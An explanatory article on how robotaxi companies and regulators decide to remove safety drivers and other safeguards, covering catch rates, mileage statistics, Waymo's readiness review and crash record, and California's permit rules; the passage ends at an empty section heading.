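# How institutions decide when to remove human backups and other safeguards from autonomous systems

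## What does a human backup do, and what changes when it is taken away?

Most automated systems that can do serious damage start out with extra safeguards. A robotaxi carries a driver who can take the wheel, and an AI coding agent asks its user before it runs a command. These safeguards cost money and slow the work down, so eventually someone has to decide whether to remove them.

On 2 December 2026, Motional, a robotaxi company that Hyundai Motor Group controls, began selling rides in Las Vegas through the Uber app in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. When the service opened in March, an employee had sat behind the wheel to monitor the road. Dnistran's *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless* reports that the driverless service began with a handful of cars, running from noon to 10 p.m. around the Strip, Downtown and some shopping districts. To support the change, Motional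 points to evidence in its *Safety Drives Us*, including simulation, closed-course tests and 2.6 million miles of supervised driving on public roads. The company's own Safety Review Board made the final decision. TÜV SÜD, an outside safety assessor, reviewed the structure of the company's argument and its supporting evidence, and Uber checked the argument against its own guidelines.

The driver in that seat was a piece of *safety scaffolding*, which is protection that an organisation puts around an automated system it does not yet trust. The organisation intends to remove this protection later. Scaffolding comes in two main forms. A *human backup* is a person who can notice and correct the system's errors before they do harm. A *conservative mode* is a setting that limits what the system may do, such as low speeds, small order sizes or a request for permission before each action. Motional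 still employs remote agents, but they help the system more than they back it up. They advise a car when it meets something confusing but can never take control, and the car determines whether their advice is safe.

Three more terms come from safety engineering. The *operating domain* is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which someone has approved the system. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains despite all the safeguards. A *safety case* is, according to the industry standard UL 4600, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) uses these definitions to describe how Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, argues that its service is safe. It limits the argument to cars without a driver and excludes testing with human specialists.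 That limit is sensible, but in all such decisions much of the evidence that a car is safe without a person in it comes from driving with one.

### The backup's three jobs

A human backup's most obvious job is to stop errors. Favarò and colleagues, using terms from the standards, explain that a hazard leads to harm only if someone is exposed to it and the event is not brought under control. A safety driver is one way to control the event, and without one the car has to do so on its own.

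The backup also produces evidence. Each time a driver takes over, the company gets a record of a situation that might have led to an accident. According to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026), its cars store data around collisions, emergency stops and disengagements (moments when the automation stops driving), and its engineers replay logged events in simulation to see how new software would respond. The company also collects its drivers' subjective feedback. After the driver is removed, the sensors still record near misses and harsh braking, but nobody in the car marks the moments when a competent person would have stepped in.

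A human backup also gives everyone else someone to hold responsible. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the job of watching an automated plant "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire or keep the skills that the responsibility demands. She also argued that people would stay in such systems partly because the public will not tolerate a high-risk system with no human component. When the human backup is removed, someone else has to take on the responsibility. At Motional it passes, at least formally, to the Safety Review Board, whose listed duties include accepting residual risk.

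Removing the backup ends all three jobs at once, though the discussion usually turns on the first.

### The catch rate

Suppose a system makes dangerous errors at a rate *e*, counting only errors that would do harm if nobody stepped in. Suppose the backup stops a share *c* of them, its *catch rate*. Then

harm with the backup = *e*(1 − *c*)

harm after removal = *e*

so removal multiplies harm by 1/(1 − *c*). Take a car that makes one such error every 10,000 miles, or 100 per million miles:

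| Catch rate *c* | Harms per million miles with the backup | Harms per million miles after removal | Harm multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 100 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| 95% | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 100 |

For the same car, removing an attentive driver who catches 95% of the errors raises harm twentyfold, while removing a driver who catches 10% raises it by a ninth.

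An institution deciding whether to remove a backup usually sees only the incident rate with the backup in place (the second column) and has to guess the rate without it (the third). Motional's self-assessment reports more than 2 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident. By the statisticians' rule of three, that record is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 incidents per million miles with drivers present. If the drivers caught 10% of the car's errors, the car without them could cause up to about 1.7 incidents per million miles. If they caught 95%, it could cause up to 30. The mileage alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. The more errors the drivers caught, the worse the record is as a guide to how the car will perform without them. The mileage also pools several generations of vehicle, so it is not a record of the present car.

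A log without interventions is just as hard to interpret. In Motional's earlier driverless tests, a "safety steward" in the passenger seat could stop the car, and Motional reports that the stewards never had to. The car may have made no dangerous errors, or it may have made a few that the stewards missed and that, by luck, caused no harm.

The simple formula needs two corrections. The first is for other safeguards. Motional's cars, for example, have an automatic emergency braking system that works independently of the main software, and they stop themselves when they detect a serious fault. The effect of removing a backup therefore depends on its *marginal catch rate*, the share it stops of the errors that every other safeguard misses. Imagine 100 dangerous errors, of which the automatic systems stop 80. A driver working without those systems would also have stopped 80, mostly the same ones,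 but stops only 5 of the 20 that the systems miss. The driver's overall catch rate is 80%, and judging by that rate alone, removal would multiply harm by five. The marginal catch rate is only 25%, so harm actually rises from 15 uncaught errors to 20. The marginal rate can also be higher than the overall rate, if the automatic systems catch sensor failures and the driver catches the software's bad judgements.

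The other correction is for harm that the backup itself causes. Bainbridge described how this happens in process plants. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching may now be an inexperienced one. When that operator takes over, the process may start to swing above and below its target, and the operator cannot easily tell whether the readings come from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Takeovers also tend to happen when something unusual is already wrong. If *h* is the rate of harm from such interventions, total harm with the backup is *e*(1 − *c*) + *h*, and the backup is worth having only if *ec* is larger than *h*. In the example above, a driver with a 10% catch rate prevents 10 harms per million miles. If the same driver's mistaken swerves and braking cause 12, the car is safer without the driver.

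So until someone knows *c*, a good record with the backup present is weak evidence that the system would be safe without it. There seem to be only two ways to find *c* without removing the driver and counting the crashes.

An organisation can plant errors, in a simulator or on a closed course, and count how many the backup stops. Ten planted errors are enough to tell a driver who catches 95% from one who catches 10%. Telling 95% from 99% takes well over a hundred, and the difference matters because removing the driver would multiply the errors that get through by 20 in the first case and by 100 in the second. Planting errors also leads operators to stop trusting the system, a problem Bainbridge noticed in a related proposal to keep operators alert by making the computer fail more often. People who know they are being tested may also watch more closely than usual.

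Another way to estimate *c* is to replay interventions. Engineers simulate what the car would have done in each recorded takeover if nobody had touched the controls, and count the cases that end in harm. If 57 takeovers prevented a crash and 3 crashes happened anyway, the backup prevented 57 of 60 crashes, so *c* is 95%. The estimate depends on how the simulation models other road users, and it is unreliable when real crashes are rare. With 57 prevented crashes and no real ones, it would be 100%, which isn't credible.

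### Why the catch rate falls

So far *c* has been a fixed number, but in practice it worsens as the system improves.

*Automation complacency* is the decline in a person's attention while watching a system that rarely fails. Bainbridge's paper is a short argument about process control and flight decks, with no experiment of its own, but it draws on vigilance studies going back to 1950. Bainbridge concluded from them that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone who must act suddenly also lacks a feel for the current state of the process, which manual operators used to get by coming into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift. A deeper difficulty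 is that if a company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experimental work, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), finds complacency when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. If so, a safety driver with nothing else to do should do better than a reviewer who is also trying to finish another task, although Bainbridge's half-hour limit would still apply to the driver. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and defend software, cites the review for the finding that complacency appears in experts as well as novices and resists training and instruction, so retraining looks like a weak remedy.

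Later work mostly extends the pattern. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) repeats the lumberjack analogy (the taller the tree, the harder it falls). As automation increases, routine performance improves, but people get markedly worse at monitoring and at reacting to failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents and holds that overseeing them wears down the abilities that oversight needs. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of repeated sessions with increasingly autonomous agents, focuses on users who keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details. This problem is hard to see from outside because a log of approvals would look normal.

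A human backup's complacency can completely hide a system's progress. If engineers cut a car's errors from 100 to 10 per million miles, but the driver gets bored and goes from catching 95% of them to catching 50%, harm with the driver present stays at 5 uncaught errors per million miles. Removing the driver would have multiplied harm by twenty before the improvement, but would only double it afterward.

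Institutions draw two opposite conclusions from this research. One is to strengthen the backup. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical, and adding alarms for rare events. She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. Slides hosted by NASA propose making it easier to see how the automation works, so that people keep their grasp of the situation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends, among other things, measuring the quality of oversight as it happens. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a strong case for the view behind these proposals. It argues that the variability of human performance is an asset, though designers tend to treat it as a liability, and that few of their own solutions would work without it.

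The opposite conclusion is that the backup should be removed, because a person who catches little adds cost and false comfort. Speed is another reason to remove it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* observes that when software patches a flaw in seconds, a human approval step is a bottleneck, and people will remove it for that reason. A low catch rate does show that removing the backup will change little, but not whether *e* was tolerable to begin with. Bainbridge argued that failures too fast for any operator require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that if such a response is impossible and failure would be unacceptable, the process should not be built.

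### Who decides, and what they gain

The developer often decides when to remove the human operator, as Motional did, and it has the most to gain. Removing the operator saves a wage in every car and shows investors that the product works. According to The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026), Motional had halted commercial operations two years earlier and cut roughly 40% of its workforce after its co-founder Aptiv withdrew funding. At the March relaunch, it promised to remove the operator by the end of 2026, and it did so four weeks before that deadline. Delay would have been expensive for the company, though this doesn't show that the board bent its criteria.

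The operator of a service may hold a veto. Uber requires a safety review before any robotaxi joins its network, but it also expects to profit from robotaxis. TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026) reports that Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said autonomous vehicles are on course to be a more profitable business for the company than human-driven rides.

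In some places, regulators decide whether a backup driver can be removed. In California, the robotaxi developer Nuro needed a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles before it could test without a driver. It received one in May 2026 and was then one of only six companies allowed to do so, according to *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026). In July, federal regulators cleared some robotaxis to run without a steering wheel, which leaves no place for a backup driver (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026). Regulators earn no fares, but they may gain a local industry and, if the cars really do drive better than people, fewer deaths. They also take a share of the blame if the cars do not.

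Users have the least say over a robotaxi and the most over a software agent. An Uber rider in Las Vegas can decline a driverless car, but a pedestrian crossing in front of one has no such choice. The user of an AI coding agent is often both the human backup and the person who decides whether to remove it, and each approval request that no longer appears saves that user time. Researchers have begun to measure how many dangerous actions these users catch.

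## How much trouble-free driving would justify removing the safety driver?

The simplest evidence a robotaxi company can offer is distance driven without trouble. The rarer the trouble, the more distance the company needs.

### From clean miles to a failure rate

Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of a failure in every mile, and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The chance of a clean mile is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* clean miles in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the failure rate at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke, set

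(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

and take logarithms of both sides:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of *n* clean miles would be below 5%. A clean record therefore rules out such rates with 95% confidence, but the true rate could be anywhere below 3/*n*.

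The same formula gives the distance needed to rule out any rate of harm worse than a *human benchmark*, the rate for people doing the same task in the same conditions. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied it to road deaths. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. The last column of the table uses the report's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph.

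| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.0109 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Serious-injury crashes | 0.21 | 14 million | 8 months |
| Reported injuries | 0.77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crashes | 1.9 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

The serious-injury benchmark comes from Waymo's safety page and covers crashes on city streets in which someone is badly hurt or killed. The other three are national figures for all roads. The choice of benchmark greatly affects the mileage required. The same proof would take under 8 million miles in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 0.39, and 30 million in Phoenix, where it is 0.10.

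Even cars safer than human drivers would also often fail a test that required 275 million miles without a death. A car that kills half as often as human drivers would pass only 22% of the time, and one that kills as often as they do would pass 5% of the time. After a single death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a car is 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes 11 billion miles.

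No company could drive RAND's 275 million miles before removing its safety drivers. Motional's 2.6 million supervised miles are less than 1% of that distance. All the companies testing in California together logged just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), and nearly half of those were driverless. At 25 mph, 275 million miles would take 11 million hours of paid supervision. Even then, the result would reflect the combined safety of the car and its safety driver. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, almost RAND's distance, but only after Waymo had decided to remove its safety drivers.

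Waiting for proof also has risks. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that driverless cars allowed on the road early might improve sooner and save more lives overall, though a bad crash could turn the public against them.

California's threshold is far lower. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that require a company to test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before testing without one. Even if all 50,000 miles were free of crashes, the upper bound on the crash rate under the rule of three would be 60 per million miles, about thirty times the human rate of reported crashes. The threshold can screen out a very bad car, but the argument for removing the driver has to come from the safety case that the state also requires.

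### What companies count instead

Minor crashes are common enough to measure. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) judged in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of low-severity crashes, but too few to draw any meaningful conclusion about severe ones. Minor crashes can stand in for severe ones only if the ratio between the two is the same for software as for people.

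There is no particular reason to expect self-driving cars to have the same ratio of serious to minor crashes as human drivers. On US city roads with limits up to 45 mph, rear-end collisions make up 34% of human crashes but 5% of fatal ones, while collisions with pedestrians or cyclists make up 2% of crashes but 33% of fatal ones. A car that had half as many rear-end collisions as human drivers but hit pedestrians and cyclists twice as often would have 15% fewer crashes and about 30% more fatal ones, if its other crashes stayed the same. Waymo's driverless cars have so far differed from human drivers in the safer direction. Roughly one in 60 of their injury crashes is serious, compared with about one in 18 in Waymo's human benchmark, so the injury count would have understated how well they avoid serious harm. Nobody could have known which way the ratio would move before the safety drivers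 were removed.

Safety drivers take over far more often than the cars crash. From 2014 California made companies report these takeovers every year as "disengagements", and outsiders used the figures to compare companies. Waymo (2019) presented its rate of one per 11,017 miles as a 50% improvement. A year later it argued that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system, and Kyle Vogt, the founder of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, called the state's report "woefully inadequate" for most uses, according to Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020).

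Both companies had an interest in saying so, but they were right. Brad Templeton, in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), noted that different teams report different things. The definition can greatly change the number. Schwall and colleagues counted every takeover, including routine ones, and found that fewer than one in a thousand would have led to contact. Since 27 of them would have, there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers in 6.1 million miles, or at least one every 226 miles. That is nearly fifty times the rate Waymo reported to California for the year before. The roads were different too, but most of the gap probably comes from what each count includes.

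The number of driver interventions can also fall without the car driving any better. This happens when a company tests on easier streets, when it tells its drivers to wait longer before they step in, or when bored drivers miss the car's errors.

California has now dropped disengagements as a metric. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no "meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report system failures, hard braking, miles driven and cars that get stuck in traffic. The industry had lobbied for the change. The new rules define a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. If a car misjudges a gap in traffic without malfunctioning and the driver takes over, the company may not have to report it, although this kind of error matters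 most once the driver has gone.

Closed courses and simulators let engineers stage situations that a car might meet only once in millions of miles. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* tested Waymo's software in simulations of real fatal collisions. When the software replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake, only 8% of the simulations ended much as the original crash had. In all of these, the car was struck from behind. The paper notes that a single simulation built from a police report may not give a stable answer.

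A library of human crashes also contains only the mistakes that humans make. In October 2021, a test car belonging to the robotaxi developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign after a diagnostic check mistook a harmless rounding discrepancy for a location error and shut down the driving system. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Test designers would probably not have thought of that scenario in advance. Simulators have the same limit, so the tens of billions of simulated miles that Waymo cites should not be counted in the rule of three. Those miles include no trials of anything the simulator's builders left out.

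Engineers can also put the software and a model of a sober driver who always watches the road through the same emergency and see which crashes. This sets a higher standard than the average motorist and needs no crash statistics. But the outcome depends heavily on when the modelled driver notices the danger, since a car at 30 mph covers 22 feet in half a second. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that real people's response times differ even in identical situations. The comparison also begins once the emergency has started, so a car that got into twice as many emergencies as a careful driver could still pass.

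### Replaying the takeovers

Counterfactual replay comes closest to showing what would happen without the driver, because it begins with moments when a real driver stepped in. Schwall and colleagues describe Waymo's method:

1. Engineers load the car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover into a simulator, along with the recorded sensor data. They run the software version that was on the car that day and let it drive on for a few seconds.
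2. They check whether the simulated car ever occupies the same space as another road user's recorded path.
3. If it does, they reconsider how the other person would have behaved. Suppose the software was slowing for a pedestrian and the safety driver overrode it and kept going. The car behind never had to brake, so its recorded path runs straight through the simulated car, although its driver would probably have braked too. A model of human collision avoidance, with a reaction time and limits on braking and swerving, therefore replaces the recorded path.
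4. If the two still touch, the engineers grade the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

Waymo applied this method to the 6.1 million miles its cars drove with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019, and added 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. It counted 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. They ranged from a pedestrian walking into a stationary car to a simulated left-turn crash that came close to being classed as severe. Eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and none was likely to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

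These counts allow a rough estimate of the drivers' catch rate. Two of the "simulated" contacts were real contacts that would have been worse without the driver, and one of the actual contacts happened in a driverless car. The supervised miles therefore included 19 real contacts, and the drivers prevented another 27, or 59% of the total. Of the seven airbag-level events in those miles, five reached that severity only in simulation. That gives a catch rate of 71%, but with so few events the 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 96%. Across that range, removing the drivers might have multiplied such crashes by anywhere from 1.4 to 27.

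Schwall and colleagues stress that another road user had broken a rule or driven badly in all eight of the airbag-level events. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because coping with other people's mistakes is a large part of a safety driver's job, and in most of those events a trained person did better than the software would have. Schwall and colleagues fairly point out that these operators had nothing to do but watch, and should outperform an ordinary motorist.

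The method's main weakness is its sensitivity to small errors. Waymo's model gave each road user one fixed response, so it could not account for a following driver who was looking at a phone. Some of the simulated crashes would not have happened in reality, and some of the replays without contact would have ended in a crash. There were more than 27,000 takeovers and only 27 simulated contacts, so if one in a thousand of the replays without contact was wrong, the number of contacts that the drivers prevented would at least double. The paper suggests assigning probabilities to a range of human responses instead, which would make the model more complex.

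The 65,000 driverless miles were too few to check the replays. The replays of the supervised miles imply about 7.5 contacts per million miles without a driver, or about half a contact in 65,000 miles, and one occurred. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles*, which covers driving up to January 2023, lists 20 contacts in a million miles, nearly three times the rate implied by the replays. Many of those miles were in dense parts of San Francisco, so the gap may come from harder streets as much as from errors in the simulation.

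Since then, direct counts have largely taken over from replay as the public measure of Waymo's safety. The human benchmarks have also improved. Schwall and colleagues warned against comparing Waymo's contacts with police statistics, because people do not report most minor bumps. Waymo now compares injuries and airbag deployments, adjusts the injury benchmark for the 32% of human drivers' injury crashes that are not reported to police, and weights its benchmarks towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Researchers cannot do the same for its competitors because, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports, the federal crash database contains no mileage and only Waymo volunteers it. A company that is about to remove its first driver has no driverless miles to count, so it still depends on replay and the other substitutes.

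### When the miles stop counting

The rule of three treats every mile as a trial of the same system. Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher in software reliability, notes that RAND's argument assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes (quoted in Jones, 2025, in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). But robotaxi companies change their software all the time. Suppose a company has 14 million clean miles, enough to meet the serious-injury benchmark, but drove only the last million with its current software. Those last million miles alone are consistent with a rate as high as 3 serious crashes per million miles, 14 times the benchmark.

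Some of the older miles should still count, since most updates leave most of the car's behaviour alone and are meant to improve the rest. How much they should count depends on what changed in the code and can't be determined from mileage. Replaying old takeovers with the new software helps to show that it has not lost an earlier skill, but this is a poor measure of overall safety because engineers used those same takeovers to improve the software. For this reason, Schwall and colleagues used the 2019 versions of the software and accepted that their results would not describe the latest car.

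California's rules only partly address software changes. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists seven kinds of change to a driverless permit, including a change in the days of operation, that trigger new mileage and safety-case requirements. Software updates are not among them. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) adds the software version to application forms so that the department can track risks by version. The department had also proposed that companies resubmit their safety case within ten business days of any material change to it, but dropped the idea after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and the work burdensome. A company may therefore be able to rewrite its planning software without driving new test miles, even though starting to drive on Sundays may require them.

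The rule also requires independent trials, which a fleet running one program doesn't provide. Copies of the same software will tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas when one human driver misreads a junction, the next usually doesn't. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the road.

A fleet's record contains far fewer trials of shared failures like this. Say 1,000 cars each drive 100 miles a day for 140 days without an incident. If each mile counts as a trial, that is 14 million trials for errors that strike one car at a time, but only 140 for a fault that would hit the whole fleet on the same day. By the rule of three, the daily chance of such a fault could still be as high as about 2%, or one every seven weeks. If there was no power cut on any of those days, the fleet has not been tested in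 one, however far it has driven. California now requires companies to report whether several of their cars became stuck at the same time. Waymo has since updated its software to handle dark traffic lights better, so the miles from before the power cut are evidence about an older version of the car.

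## How did Waymo decide, and did the results bear it out?

Waymo has removed its safety drivers several times, as it moved into new places and onto new kinds of road. It first did so in autumn 2017 in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, where its cars began driving on public streets with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo had just published a safety report with its mileage and testing methods, but outsiders had no estimate of how many crashes the safety drivers had been preventing.

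On 8 October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. About three weeks later, it published the study by Schwall and colleagues, which included the replayed takeovers and 65,000 driverless miles. Waymo could use those figures when it decided to open the service, but they were not yet public when the first riders took their trips.

Waymo next removed the driver in San Francisco, starting with rides for its employees in 2022. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. The fire department had objected that robotaxis got in the way of its crews. Waymo's public driverless record then covered about a million miles. Human drivers in San Francisco would have about 0.4 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so even a record with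 no such crashes would have been too little evidence that Waymo's cars had a lower rate.

By 2025 Waymo's cars had driven enough miles for researchers to count serious crashes directly. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles, over which human drivers would have had about a dozen serious crashes. In November 2025 the company began taking passengers on freeways, which its published crash comparison leaves out. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a year later the company was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, with freeway trips in five.

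### California's three steps

A robotaxi company in California first tests with a safety driver, then tests without one, and then deploys the cars, which means offering them to the public. Each step needs its own permit from the DMV.

Waymo's *Application Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Tester Program* (2018) shows what the second step involved when it was new. Waymo had to certify that it had tested its 52 cars under controlled conditions resembling the operating domain and had reasonably concluded that they were safe there. The state also required $5 million of insurance, notice to local authorities, a plan for dealing with the police and an outline of the training for remote staff. It did not require a crash rate, a minimum number of test miles or a comparison with human drivers. Waymo had to attach a safety assessment only if it had already published one. Waymo volunteered that its cars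 had driven 5 million miles on public roads and that it simulated more than a billion miles a year. The state granted the permit that October.

The application covered a broad operating domain of all hours, light rain, fog and roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, including freeways. It excluded snow, heavy rain and flooded roads. Waymo used little of this permission for years, so its own choices limited its driving more than the state did.

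The rules that California approved in April 2026 require more, including a safety case. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that the 50,000-mile minimum applies to each of the two testing phases. Waymo had driven a hundred times that distance before its 2018 application, so the mileage rule would not have delayed it, though the safety case requirement might have.

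The state also has more ways to act after a company removes its drivers. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington. The DMV can demand information about risky behaviour. It can restrict part of a permit and leave the rest in force, as it did to Waymo in November 2026.

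### The review inside the company

Waymo holds a formal *readiness review* to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before any new version of its system carries passengers without a driver. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, describe the review's twelve criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). The criteria fall roughly into three groups: the engineering, the driving, and the handling of known problems.

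| Group | Criterion | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and the harm that could follow |
| | Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its test |
| Driving | Collision avoidance | Emergencies that other road users start, compared with a model of an attentive driver |
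| | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human rates |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| | Rules of the road | Scores on test scenarios and violation rates for priority rules |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High severity | Performance in foreseeable situations that could badly injure someone |
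| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each software bug |
| | Risk management | Whether staff resolve risks above "very low" on time |
| | Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the option of suspending the service |

One criterion is predicted collision risk, which Waymo estimates from real crashes and from simulated crashes produced by replaying takeovers and near misses. Other criteria measure whether people have finished their work, such as the share of safety analyses they have completed.

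The review has three tiers. Each method has an owner, who recommends its target, oversees the analysis and writes the report on a candidate release. A steering committee of senior leaders considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins. Otherwise, a company under pressure to launch could choose targets that its cars had already met.

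Approval comes with limits. The board can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog from the operating domain, release the software to the fleet in stages, cap the total mileage and divide that mileage among cities. A mileage cap limits harm even when the crash rate is uncertain. Suppose the worst plausible rate for a new release is one serious crash per million miles, about five times the human rate. With a cap of 200,000 miles, the company would expect at most 0.2 serious crashes before it reviews the results and decides whether to continue.

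This process is serious and more specific than what most companies have made public. But outsiders can't use it to check a decision, because Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. They say industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use. There is also no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues describe a "qualitative aggregation of residual risk" and consider a fully quantitative total unachievable at present. They are probably right, since nobody has a good way to weigh a cybersecurity flaw against a stranded car. But fixed targets give less protection without a formula, because no criterion has formal priority and the board can decide that strong results elsewhere outweigh a missed target. Even so, single events have blocked or restricted some of Waymo's deployments.

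All three tiers are inside the company. Waymo's safety case is written by internal safety experts who are separate from the people who run the review, and another internal reviewer checks their work for bias. Waymo reports that an outside audit of its remote-assistance programme found that the programme follows industry best practice and that the cars count as autonomous. These findings have no bearing on whether the Safety Board's targets are strict enough.

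### The crash record

Over the 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, Waymo's crash rates on surface streets, compared with its benchmarks for human drivers, were:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
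| Airbag deployed in the car being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

The first row works out to about 3 serious crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but the gap is much larger than chance would explain. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear collisions, the figures were 88 and 169. Waymo's cars can avoid running red lights, but they have less control over whether another driver hits them from behind.

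Waymo bases its human benchmark on police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. The second figure is the right comparison for a fleet that counts only its own cars and miles. Nationally, the human rate is 1.9 per million miles when counting crashes and 3.3 when counting crashed vehicles, so using the crash rate would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

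Waymo also weights the benchmarks by location. It adjusts them for unreported crashes, except for the serious-injury benchmark, which may therefore be a little low.

San Francisco affects the comparison most. It accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the serious crashes expected of human drivers, because its benchmark crash rate is so high. If that benchmark were twice the true rate, correcting it would lower the expected total from about 57 to 41, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 93%. The overall benchmark would have to be nearly twenty times too high to erase the difference.

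Waymo is evaluating its own safety, since it chose the benchmarks and its employees wrote most of the studies. It answers this objection well by pointing out that the crash reports come from a mandatory federal reporting system, the methods have been peer reviewed, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. But outsiders still depend on Waymo for the number of miles driven.

Ordinary drivers may also be the wrong comparison, since they include drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo says that nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. Insurance claims do allow a comparison with newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent models, and 92% fewer than drivers in general. Human crash rates are also higher late at night, and the available mileage data cannot be adjusted for that.

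Two other limits matter more. The figures leave out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles there for a comparison. They also count only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car, including when another driver hits one that has stopped in the road. The table would not show a Waymo holding up an ambulance for ten minutes, even if the delay did more harm than a minor collision. California has started to deal with such delays separately, and will fine a company whose cars block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

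### School buses and closed roads

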